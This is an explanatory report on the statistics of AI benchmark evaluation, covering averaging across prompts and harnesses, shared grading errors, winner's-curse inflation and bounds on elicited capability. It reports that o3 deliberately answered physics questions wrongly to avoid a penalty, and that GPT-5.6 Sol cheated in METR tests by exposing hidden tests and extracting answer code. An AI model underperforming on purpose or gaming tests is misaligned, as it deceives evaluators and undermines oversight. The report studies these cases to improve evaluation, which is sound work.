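An average over conditions is useful if they all measure the same thing and together represent the range of setups the evaluator cares about. Messing counts harnesses as prompt variants, so the rule that variants must belong to one family also applies to harnesses. Harnesses with similar tools, memory and limits may belong to one family, but the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses do not, because only one preserves the model's reasoning.

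Even a prompt can fail the test. Messing wrote a fifth MMLU prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Marking these responses wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the prompt because its low scores would have reflected the missing instruction rather than the model's knowledge.

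On Liu and Han's larger set, Qwen3.8-27B's pass rates were 78.2% in Claude Code, 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent and 70.1% in OpenCode. If an evaluator wants to know how well the model fixes software bugs in the harnesses programmers commonly use, and programmers use these three equally often, the average of 75.9% is a sensible estimate. The lower score in OpenCode then counts as harness variation and widens the interval around that estimate. For a programmer who has already chosen OpenCode, the relevant estimate is 70.1%.

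Whether to average scores across conditions depends on whether the conditions address the same question, which can't be judged from the gap between their scores. With 32 times the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 does about as well in Terminus 2 as in Codex, but someone who needs results within the standard limit would still lose about 20 points by choosing Terminus 2.

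## Can conditions agree and all be wrong?

If a model scores close to 75% with each of twenty prompts, all twenty scores could still misstate its accuracy. Their close agreement only rules out large errors that differ from prompt to prompt. An error that shifts every score in the same direction leaves them just as close together.

### What the spread leaves out

Each condition score can be written as a sum:

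Condition score = target + shared error + the condition's own error

If each condition's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the part of the error shared by all conditions has variance ρσ², and the part specific to each condition has variance σ²(1−ρ).

Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 80% is tested under four conditions. A shared error lowers every score by 5 points, and the conditions' individual errors are +2, −1, 0 and −1 points. The scores are 77, 74, 75 and 74, which average 75. Without the shared error, they would be 82, 79, 80 and 79, which average 80. In both cases, the scores differ from their average by +2, −1, 0 and −1 points.

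The sample variance of the scores depends only on these differences, so it estimates σ²(1−ρ) instead of σ². The usual standard error is the square root of this variance divided by k, the number of conditions. The true variance of the average also contains the term ρσ², as derived earlier, which makes the true standard error larger by this factor:

True standard error / reported standard error = √[1 + kρ/(1−ρ)]

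The table shows the effect when each condition has a standard error of 6 points and the correlation is 0.5. The last column assumes normally distributed errors and an accurate estimate of the spread.

| Conditions | Reported standard error | True standard error | How often a nominal 95% interval contains the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.90 | 4.65 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 4.35 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.42 | 4.26 | 15% |

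Going from 20 conditions to 100 more than halves the reported error but lowers the true one by only 2%.

Adding more conditions of the same kind can't reveal the error they share, because every score includes the model's true accuracy and the shared error only as a sum. A true accuracy of 80% with a shared error of −5 points produces the same scores as a true accuracy of 75% with no shared error. Extra conditions only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

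An evaluator can use item results to estimate one kind of shared error, which comes from the particular items drawn. A benchmark contains many items, so the variation between them shows how much the average could change with another draw. The evaluator can't estimate the error from a faulty grader this way, because there is only one grader and the items it always marks wrong look like very hard items. A correlation calculated from item results therefore leaves out part of the shared error, and even the 4.35 points in the table would be too low if the grader were faulty.

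### Faults that every condition inherits

One common source of shared error is the parser, the program that extracts the model's answer from its response. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examined the published parser for ScienceQA, a set of science questions. The parser accepts "The answer is X." but not "The answer is (X).", the format the tested models usually used. When it found no answer, the scorer substituted a random guess. Accepting both formats raised a Llama model's score on the same stored responses from 44.8% to 74.3%. In cybersecurity tests, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its answer had to match exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

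In Hua and colleagues' study, rigid grading widened the spread of scores between prompts. But the fault stays hidden if every prompt leads the model to answer in the same format and the grader isn't built to accept it. Messing's rule that prompt variants should keep the same answer format makes their average score easier to interpret, but also makes this fault harder to notice.

Parser errors can raise scores too. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* compared the scorer's decisions with human readings of 65 responses by the model Pixtral-12B on the benchmark MMAD. The scorer wrongly gave credit for 40 responses and never wrongly withheld it.

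Comparing two models cancels a parser's errors only if the errors affect both models equally. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that one set of extraction rules failed on 25.2% of Llama-3 8B's responses to the science benchmark GPQA, but on only 3.6% of Gemma-3 27B's. Some of the responses the rules failed on may have contained no answer. The failure rate for the same Llama model was 0.1% on ARC-Challenge, so a parser that works on one benchmark may fail on another.

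The scoring rule can be at fault even when the parser works as intended. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* describes a test in which only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses were readable, and both were correct. The model scored 100% when only readable answers were counted and 0.2% when all questions were counted.

In programming benchmarks, the scoring rule is usually a set of software tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they check for details that the task never mentions, while others are so lax that incomplete solutions pass. The best models now pass 80.3% of the 731 public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark must consist of broken tasks that these models pass. Overly strict tests lower the score and lax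 ones raise it, so it isn't clear whether the overall score is too high or too low.

A judge model that misunderstands an item will tend to misgrade it under every prompt. Messing analysed safety ratings by three judge models on the benchmark AILuminate. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Using many prompts with a single judge would not reduce the largest source of error.

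Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and together they provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges.

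Evaluators who have one model write all their paraphrases take a similar risk. If that model misreads an ambiguous instruction, the mistake may appear in every version. Its paraphrases are also likely to be fluent and free of typos, so they reveal little about how the tested model handles messier questions. Mizrahi and colleagues discarded invalid paraphrases, which helps with misreadings but doesn't add messier questions.

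Finally, all the conditions may elicit the model's abilities poorly in the same way. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from published evaluations. Adding missing tools often improved results by more than 10%, and some agents received conflicting instructions from the benchmark and the harness. A model may also underperform on purpose. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty for doing too well.

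Rewording the prompt may leave all of these problems in place. The problems also lower scores far more often than they raise them, so they don't cancel out across conditions. As with testing through an API, whether they count as errors depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A missing tool, for example, is an error only if the evaluator wants to know what the model can do with the right tools.

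### One judge and one prompt on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by having people vote on pairs of answers. Messing had three judge models score 4,676 of these matches with five versions of the grading prompt, then simulated evaluations that used only one judge and one prompt. The nominal 95% intervals were reasonably accurate with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the target only 78% of the time.

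As with single-prompt scores on a longer benchmark, the intervals narrow around the wrong value. The result from one judge and prompt doesn't have to be far from the average over all of them for the coverage to fall to 78%. The target was 38.9%, so if each match is a simple win or loss, the standard error with 2,000 matches is about 1.1 points. A standard deviation of about 1.4 points across judge-and-prompt combinations would then be enough.

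Messing's own intervals, which include variation between judges and prompts, contained the target at least 95% of the time. But Messing defined the target as the average over the same three judges and five prompts, so the simulation couldn't detect an error common to all three judges.

Human votes provide an outside check. When the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. When the judges chose directly between two answers, averaging raised agreement from 68.3% to 69.6%. People disagree with one another about which answer is better, so the remaining disagreement isn't all due to the judges.

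### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of scoring method can affect an evaluation's result more than all of its random error. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

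| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The standard method's interval contains neither of the other two estimates because it only reflects uncertainty under that method. Averaging over more prompts or reruns scored the same way would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still depend on the scoring method.

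None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a loophole. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks. METR didn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond the state of the art.

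METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Varying the wording might therefore have shown how much the result depended on cheating, but it couldn't have settled how to score the cheating.

### Ways to find a shared error

To find a shared error, an evaluator needs a check that doesn't share it. The most direct check for grading errors is to mark a random sample of transcripts by hand. Suppose the automatic grader wrongly fails 7% of all runs and wrongly passes 1%, so its score is 6 points too low. If the evaluator correctly marks 200 transcripts of different items, the average difference between the two sets of marks estimates this error with a standard error of 2.0 points. That is precise enough to detect the error, which running another twenty prompts with the same grader would not reveal.

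Transcripts can also expose faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 agents on τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test with 50 tasks. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models then reviewed the full transcripts, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks: nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

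On average, agents solved 20.8% of tasks on all five attempts across the full benchmark, and 40.0% when the faulty tasks were excluded. These figures imply that agents consistently solved only about 2% of the faulty tasks. Removing any tasks that agents rarely solve would raise the average, even if the tasks were sound, so the finding depends on the manual checks. Agents also might not score 40.0% if the faulty tasks were repaired, since those tasks might be harder or easier than the rest.

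Reading only failed runs will mostly uncover faults that lower the score, so evaluators have to read successful runs too if they want to find inflated scores. CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends reviewing transcripts for cheating and notes that this can also reveal more basic problems with tools, tasks or how the model is connected. The choice of cases to review also affects which faults evaluators find. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so any faults in the other 445 would have gone unnoticed.

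Evaluators can also use a different kind of grader. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written code that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. The share of tasks solved was about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standards than by the automatic tests (standard error 2.7).

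To check how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them human-written code that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of it, so METR divided the maintainers' approval rates by 0.68. Without this correction, the gap would have been 35 points. The correction works like a known-answer test, in which the evaluator gives a grader answers already known to be right or wrong. A few very easy questions can also test the rest of the setup. If a capable model appears to get them wrong, the parser or the harness is probably at fault.

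Some of the gap between the maintainers' decisions and the test results comes from different standards of success rather than grading error, because the maintainers rejected some working code for poor style. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and METR doesn't claim they couldn't meet the maintainers' standard.

Better grading can't show whether a model would have done better with other forms of elicitation. One way to investigate this is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples instead of relying on a prompt. If a little fine-tuning raises the score far above the best prompted score, the prompts probably shared a weakness, although the training may also have taught the model something new. If the score stays the same, that is some evidence against problems that training would fix, such as an unfamiliar answer format. The model may still have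 lacked a necessary tool, or the tests may have been faulty.

### When agreement is still evidence

Agreement among judges that are not fully independent can still be useful evidence, but it is weaker than agreement among independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the majority verdict of nine models was correct on 72.0% of all items and on 90.9% of the items where all nine agreed. If the judges had been independent, with the same average accuracy, their unanimous verdicts would have been correct 99.99% of the time.

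An evaluator learns more from two methods agreeing if the second would probably have disagreed had the first been wrong. Suppose an evaluator sees a 30% chance that a grading fault has shifted a score by 10 points. If there were no fault, a second evaluation would give a similar score 90% of the time. If the second evaluation uses a very different grader that would agree only 10% of the time when the first is faulty, agreement lowers the chance of a fault from 30% to about 5%. But if there is an 80% chance that the second grader shares the first grader's fault, agreement lowers the chance only to 26%. If the second grader is certain to share the fault, agreement doesn't lower the chance at all.

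Judges from different developers can still make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier judges and smaller open-weight judges was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83, even though the open-weight judges were much less accurate. But less correlated errors don't guarantee a more accurate verdict if the added judges are weak. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

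Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure both the accuracy of the judges and the mistakes they share. The trusted answers need not be perfect. When they deliberately changed up to 10% of the answers, the estimated correlation among their ten open-weight judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

Agreement is also weaker evidence if the evaluator adjusted the second method until it matched the first. If an evaluator keeps repairing a new harness while its score is below the old one, and stops once it reaches the old score, agreement is likely whether or not the old score was right.

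Agreement between two conditions can be good evidence against one fault without ruling out another. METR found little difference between Claude Opus 4.5's results in the ReAct and Claude Code harnesses. The two harnesses give the model different tools and instructions, so the result makes it less likely that a weakness of either was holding the model back, but it doesn't show that the tasks were scored correctly. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Running the model in a second harness with the same scoring would probably not have revealed the bug.

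## Do more conditions reveal the best a model can do?

The average score across conditions shows how a model usually performs. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone break into computer networks needs the best score, because an attacker would keep whichever prompt or harness worked.

### Why safety evaluators want the best score

METR, formerly called ARC Evals, described this approach in example guidelines in 2024. The aim was a score that represents what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work on its prompts, tools or training. If someone steals a model or its developer publishes it, others can fine-tune it. Even if they can't, users of a widely available model may try many approaches, and it is hard to predict what clever prompting might achieve. METR therefore recommended testing the highest-performing version of the model and its harness.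 It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it described its advice as reasoned guesses.

At least one developer has since adopted a similar policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework, apparently OpenAI's, that calls for testing with the highest capability settings, the best available harnesses, and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. The tests are meant to approximate what the attackers in the developer's threat model could get out of the model. The framework still treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

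### The expected maximum

Suppose k conditions give normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, which is zero or positive. Each score is then the sum of three parts:

Score under condition i = μ + σ√ρ × Z₀ + σ√(1−ρ) × Zᵢ

Z₀ and all the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Z₀ is the same for every condition, so it moves all the scores together and has no effect on which is highest. It also averages zero. The expected maximum is therefore:

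Expected maximum = μ + σ√(1−ρ) × (expected maximum of k independent standard normals)

The last factor is 1.16 for five conditions, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. If each score has a standard deviation of 5 points and the correlation is 0.5, the highest score is on average 4.1 points above the mean with five conditions, 6.6 with 20 and 8.9 with 100.

Correlation between conditions matters less for finding a model's best score than for estimating its average. At ρ = 0.5, twenty conditions estimate an average only as precisely as 1.9 independent ones would, but their expected maximum is about as high as that of six or seven independent ones. In this statistical model, the expected maximum rises without limit as conditions are added, but slowly. Going from 100 conditions to 1,000 adds only 2.6 points in the example.

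### Luck and missed conditions

The highest measured score can overstate or understate the best a model can do. Scores differ between conditions partly because the model does better under some of them and partly because of noise. The top-scoring condition probably benefited from noise, so its score tends to be too high, an error called selection inflation or the winner's curse. But the evaluator may also have missed a better condition, which would make the highest score too low.

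Suppose an evaluator tests 20 conditions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each measurement adds independent noise with the same standard deviation. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or 4.24 points, and the highest is on average 1.87 standard deviations, or 7.9 points, above the mean. True differences account for half of the variance in measured scores, so on average half of that lead is real, and the top-scoring condition's true score is about 4.0 points above the mean. The highest true score among the 20 conditions is on average 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points above the mean.

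The winning condition's measured score is therefore 3.96 points higher than its true score and 2.3 points higher than the best true score in the set. Someone who adopts that condition gets 1.6 points less than the best tested condition would have given.

The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of conditions, in points above the mean.

| Conditions | Winner's measured score | Winner's true score | Best true score in the set |
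|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Testing more conditions finds a better one, but it also inflates the best score further. If the conditions didn't differ at all, the best of 20 would still score 5.6 points above the mean by luck alone.

The 20 conditions may also leave out much better ones. If they are a random sample from 1,000 possible wordings with the same spread, the best of the 1,000 is about 9.7 points above the mean, so even the inflated 7.9 is too low. A different kind of condition can make a larger difference, as the harness that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning did on ARC-AGI-3. Missing better conditions makes the estimate too low and noise makes it too high, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, since the first depends on what the evaluator didn't try and the second on how noisy the test is.

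### Scoring the winner on fresh items

An evaluator can remove selection inflation by choosing the winner on one set of items and scoring it again on a separate set, because the winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. In the example, the winner's average lead over the mean falls from 7.9 points to its true value of 4.0.

Even when retested on fresh items, the winner is still 1.6 points below the best of the 20 conditions, and further below any better condition the evaluator didn't try. Using more items to choose the winner would shrink the 1.6-point gap. If all the noise comes from the choice of items and random variation between runs, four times as many items would halve it and raise the winner's true lead from 4.0 to 5.0 points.

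Rerunning the best-scoring prompt on the same items removes only part of the overestimate of its performance on similar items. In the earlier 200-item example, the best of 20 prompts would score 4.9 points above the mean after one run each, but its true lead on similar items would be 2.8 points. Reruns on the same 200 items would lower the estimate only to 3.9, because the prompt scored best partly by happening to suit those items. The 3.9-point lead would be correct for accuracy on those 200 items alone.

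METR's guidelines include a similar safeguard, in which evaluators improve the prompts and tools on a development set and take the final score from a separate test set. A much higher score on the development set suggests that they have fitted the prompts and tools too closely to that set's tasks.

Automatic prompt search makes inflated scores more likely because it tests many candidates on the same items. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose freezing the shortlist of prompts when the search ends, then repeatedly splitting a separate pool of items in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. In their simulations and in tests on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, simply reporting the winning prompt's score could overstate performance and change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

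Their main experiments, however, estimate something close to average performance over the shortlist rather than best performance, because a prompt that scores 10 percentage points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. The method can weight high-scoring prompts more heavily, which would suit a safety evaluation better.

Evaluators without spare items can estimate the inflation by resampling. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) do this for leaderboards, where the winner is the best of many models. They repeatedly draw a random subset of the benchmark's tasks, rank the models on it, and record how much higher the winner scores on the subset than on the full benchmark. They then scale the average excess down to match the full number of tasks.

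On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the method lowers the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the method reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

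The same correction could apply to one model tested under many conditions, since Xu and colleagues count each pairing of model and harness as one entry. It would correct for luck in the choice of tasks, but like testing on fresh items, it wouldn't show how the model performs under untested conditions.

### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also exploit selection inflation by testing several model variants in private and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before it launched Llama 4.

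Messing calculated how much a developer would gain from luck alone by submitting 27 equally good variants and reporting the highest rating. The expected gain is the standard deviation of the rating error multiplied by about 2.0, the expected maximum of 27 standard normals. Messing estimated that error by resampling the 4,676 Arena matches mentioned earlier, a median of only 163 per model. Messing then projected the gain to 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model launches on the live leaderboard. The table gives the gain in Elo points, the rating scale for such matches. A lead of 56 points means winning about 58% of the time.

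| Who judges the matches | Gain with the resampled matches | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judge models with five prompts each | 32 | 7 |

When people judge the matches, extra votes remove most of the rating gain from choosing the best of several results. They remove much less of it when one model judges with one prompt, because that judge's own error remains. Averaging over three judges and five prompts lowers the projected gain from 41 points to 7. Averaging over several conditions therefore makes a rating harder to exploit, whereas choosing the best result inflates it.

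A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a much larger effect, a rise of about 50 points from testing just 20 variants. If the scores are roughly normal, that implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants, compared with about 5 points in Messing's projection for human votes. Most of the simulated rise would have to come from real differences between the variants, or from ratings based on far fewer votes. To the extent that the differences are real, the published model is better than the others, and its higher rating is deserved.

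### Success in at least one try

An attacker who can tell whether an attempt has worked can try several prompts on each task and keep any success, so no single prompt has to work on every task. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be 1 − (1−s)ⁿ. With s = 50%, this is 75% for two tries and 99.9% for ten.

Real results fall short of this formula because some items are harder than others. In the earlier example, a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in one half of a benchmark and a 10% chance in the other half, so its average is still 50%. Two tries both fail on 1% of the easy problems and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall, so at least one succeeds on 59% of problems instead of 75%. With ten tries, at least one succeeds on 83%.

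Jensen's inequality shows why the formula is always too high when difficulty varies. It states that the average of a convex function, one whose graph curves upward, is at least as large as the function of the average. If θ is the model's chance of solving a particular item, the chance that all n tries fail is (1−θ)ⁿ, which is convex in θ. Averaged over items, the chance of total failure is therefore at least (1−s)ⁿ, where s is the average of θ. Subtracting both from 1 gives:

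Average chance of at least one success ≤ 1 − (1−s)ⁿ

With two or more tries, the two sides are equal only if every item has the same θ, which makes the correlation between tries zero. For exactly two tries, the shortfall is ρs(1−s), the covariance of the two results. In the example, it is 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, the difference between 75% and 59%. Bay and Yearick give the general proof for repeated answers to one prompt. The proof also holds for different prompts if the evaluator draws them at random from one family.

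With more tries, the shortfall depends mainly on how many items the model hardly ever solves, so the correlation alone doesn't determine it. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, all n tries fail on an average of 1/(n+1) of them. Getting that share down to 10% then takes nine tries, and getting it down to 1% takes 99. The formula for independent tries would put it below 1% after seven.

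In Bay and Yearick's logs, Llama-3-8B got 27% of its answers right on the MATH benchmark. With 10,000 answers per problem, it solved 98% of the problems at least once, but the independent formula would predict that rate after only 13 answers. In the same logs, the smaller Llama-3.2-1B also got about 27% of its answers right on another set of mathematics problems. It solved 88% of them at least once with 256 answers per problem, a rate the formula would predict after seven.

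These figures describe what someone could achieve if they could recognise a right answer. Llama-3.2-1B's most common answer was right on only 45% of the problems, so a user who had to choose by vote would get about half of the 88%. But a user with a reliable check can treat a program that tries several prompts and keeps what works as a harness, and its score could reasonably count as the model's best performance.

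### Questions solved under every wording or any wording

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues measured 13 models' success on questions from four benchmarks, giving each question in its original wording and in several paraphrases. They turned off random sampling so that differences would come from the wording. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning.

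The table shows some of their results on TruthfulQA, which tests for common false beliefs, and SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Benchmark | Under every wording | Average over wordings | Under at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 58.5 | 73.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, with reasoning | TruthfulQA | 69.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 |
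| Llama-3 8B | TruthfulQA | 13.1 | 29.6 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 25.0 | 37.4 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 7.6 | 17.4 | 31.0 |

For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the gap between the outer columns is 27 points. It would be far wider if results under different wordings were independent. With an average accuracy of 73.7% and just four independent wordings, the model would answer 30% of questions correctly under every wording and 99.5% under at least one.

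Faghih and colleagues interpret a correct answer under at least one wording to mean that the model knows the answer but doesn't always retrieve it. They argue that a lucky guess is unlikely when the model has to write out its answer, so one correct answer is strong evidence of knowledge. This argument is reasonable for a question with thousands of plausible answers but less so for one with only two or three.

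Grading errors can also inflate the last column. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers at random, testing nine wordings would make 8.6% of the questions a model never solves look solved. On these two benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues accepted a grade only if at least three of four judge models agreed, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove errors the judges share.

Much of this apparent knowledge is hard to use in practice. When Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase each question before answering, GPT-4.1's score on part of SimpleQA rose only from 39.4% to 41.8%, although it could answer about 49% of the questions under at least one wording. GPT-4o's score fell from 20.9% to 18.4%.

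The results for the two mathematics benchmarks are less clear because the paper gives conflicting figures for the share of questions solved under every wording. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, it gives both 70.0% and 87.2%, with 96.5% solved under at least one wording. The lower figure fits the other results better, because two randomly chosen wordings gave different results about 8% of the time. If 87.2% were right, only 9.3% of questions would have mixed results, and two randomly chosen wordings could differ at most about 5% of the time.

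Faulty paraphrases may have lowered the GSM8K figures too. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the sampled pairs, and each question had about eight paraphrases. If the annotators were always right and the faults occurred at random, nearly half the questions would have at least one paraphrase that changed the meaning.

### Can a failed search set an upper bound?

Suppose an evaluator tries 100 prompts, drawn at random from some family, on a dangerous task and all of them fail. If a working prompt works every time, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the family works, because at 3% the chance of 100 failures would be only about 5%. But one working prompt may be all an attacker needs. If one prompt in 1,000 works, all 100 of the evaluator's prompts will still fail 90% of the time, while an attacker who tries 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of finding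 one that works. The failed search therefore limits how common working prompts are likely to be, but it doesn't limit the model's best performance.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that a stronger conclusion requires testers who are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. In its example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. If the contractors can't get the model to do the task, the terrorists probably can't either.

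Equal effort isn't enough for this argument, because the attackers may be luckier. Let x be the chance that the attackers' search fails, and suppose the testers try r times as many prompts from the same family. The chance that the testers fail and the attackers succeed is then xʳ(1−x). Whatever share of prompts works, this chance is at most 25% if both sides make the same number of attempts, 3.5% if the testers make ten times as many, and 0.4% if they make 100 times as many. These limits don't apply if the attackers have better tools, or if they learn from near misses while the testers draw prompts at random.

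METR's guidelines recommend that evaluators read the failed runs and check whether a simple fix would have helped. If a bug cut off the instructions, or the agent submitted its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left, they fix the problem and try again or count the run as a success. If the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult concept, there may be no obvious fix. When only failures of that kind remain, they are stronger evidence that other people would fail too than results from another hundred paraphrases of the prompt, which can all leave the same weakness in place. METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and suggests that another team test this claim by trying to improve it.

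Any such bound is temporary. Redwood Research limits its argument to deployments where the model and its environment stay fixed, and recommends repeating the tests as prompting and training methods improve. Repeating the tests works only while the model remains on the developer's secure servers, where the developer can respond if new methods make it dangerous. Once the weights are public, the testers would have to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which Redwood Research thinks is probably impossible. The argument is also weaker if the model may be underperforming on purpose.

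*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests at the time generally could not rule out a given harmful capability. When testers fail to elicit a capability, the result can still support the narrower claim that people with fewer resources and no better methods are unlikely to elicit it for now.

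## How many conditions are enough, and how should they be chosen?

No single number of conditions suits every evaluation. Five prompts may be enough for a benchmark of 200 items and too few for one of 2,000, because differences between prompts make up more of the error on the longer benchmark. An evaluator can work out a suitable number in five steps:

1. Name the target, including the family of conditions it covers.
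2. Run a small crossed pilot, in which every item meets every condition.
3. Estimate the variance components from the pilot.
4. Put the components into the crossed-design formula to project the standard error of each design the budget allows.
5. Spend the budget on the best design, then re-estimate the components from the full results.

A pilot can't reveal an error that all its conditions share, so this is also a good time to read some transcripts.

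### Estimating ρ from a pilot

Suppose a pilot runs 50 items once under each of five prompts. Analysis of variance reduces the 250 results to three numbers, called mean squares:

- The items mean square is the variance of the 50 item averages, multiplied by 5.
- The prompts mean square is the variance of the five condition scores, multiplied by 50.
- The residual mean square measures what the item and prompt averages leave unexplained. For each cell, the evaluator subtracts the item's average and the prompt's average from the result and adds back the overall average. The sum of the squares of these 250 remainders, divided by 49 × 4, is the residual mean square.

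The residual mean square estimates interaction and replicate error together. The items mean square estimates the same quantity plus five times the item component, and the prompts mean square estimates it plus 50 times the condition component. Subtraction therefore separates them:

Item component = (items mean square − residual mean square) / 5

Condition component = (prompts mean square − residual mean square) / 50

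With the components from the earlier 200-item example, the three mean squares would average 0.86, 0.08 and 0.06, which yields the original components of 0.16 for items and 0.0004 for prompts. If the target covers only these prompts, the correlation ρ is the item component divided by the sum of the item and residual components, or 0.16/0.22 = 0.73. If it covers similar prompts, the earlier formula for the correlation between condition scores gives 0.53 for 200 items.

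This pilot estimates the 0.73 fairly well, with a standard error of about 0.05 if the errors are roughly normal. Its estimate of the condition component is much worse because it uses only five condition scores. The estimate would be negative in over 40% of such pilots. If the true standard deviation between prompts is 2 points, even a pilot with exactly average mean squares couldn't rule out a value of almost 9. Running 20 prompts on the same items would lower that upper limit to about 4 points. An evaluator whose pilot gives a zero or negative condition component should therefore plan for a plausible positive value rather than assume that prompts don't matter.

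### Mixed models

Analysis of variance is simplest when the table has no gaps. A mixed model can estimate the same components from an incomplete table by finding the values that best fit the results. Messing fits this kind of model with restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method that corrects for estimating the averages from the same data. The usual software doesn't return negative components, but it may return a zero estimate, which needs the same caution as a negative one.

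The evaluator has to decide which factors to treat as random, meaning the tested values stand for a larger family, and which to treat as fixed. Messing treats items and prompts as random but temperature and model as fixed, because evaluators usually choose those two on purpose.

A linear mixed model only approximates right-or-wrong results. On MMLU, Messing also fitted a logistic version, which models the log-odds of a correct answer. Items remained by far the largest source of variance, at 71.4%, while the share due to prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

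### Clustered standard errors

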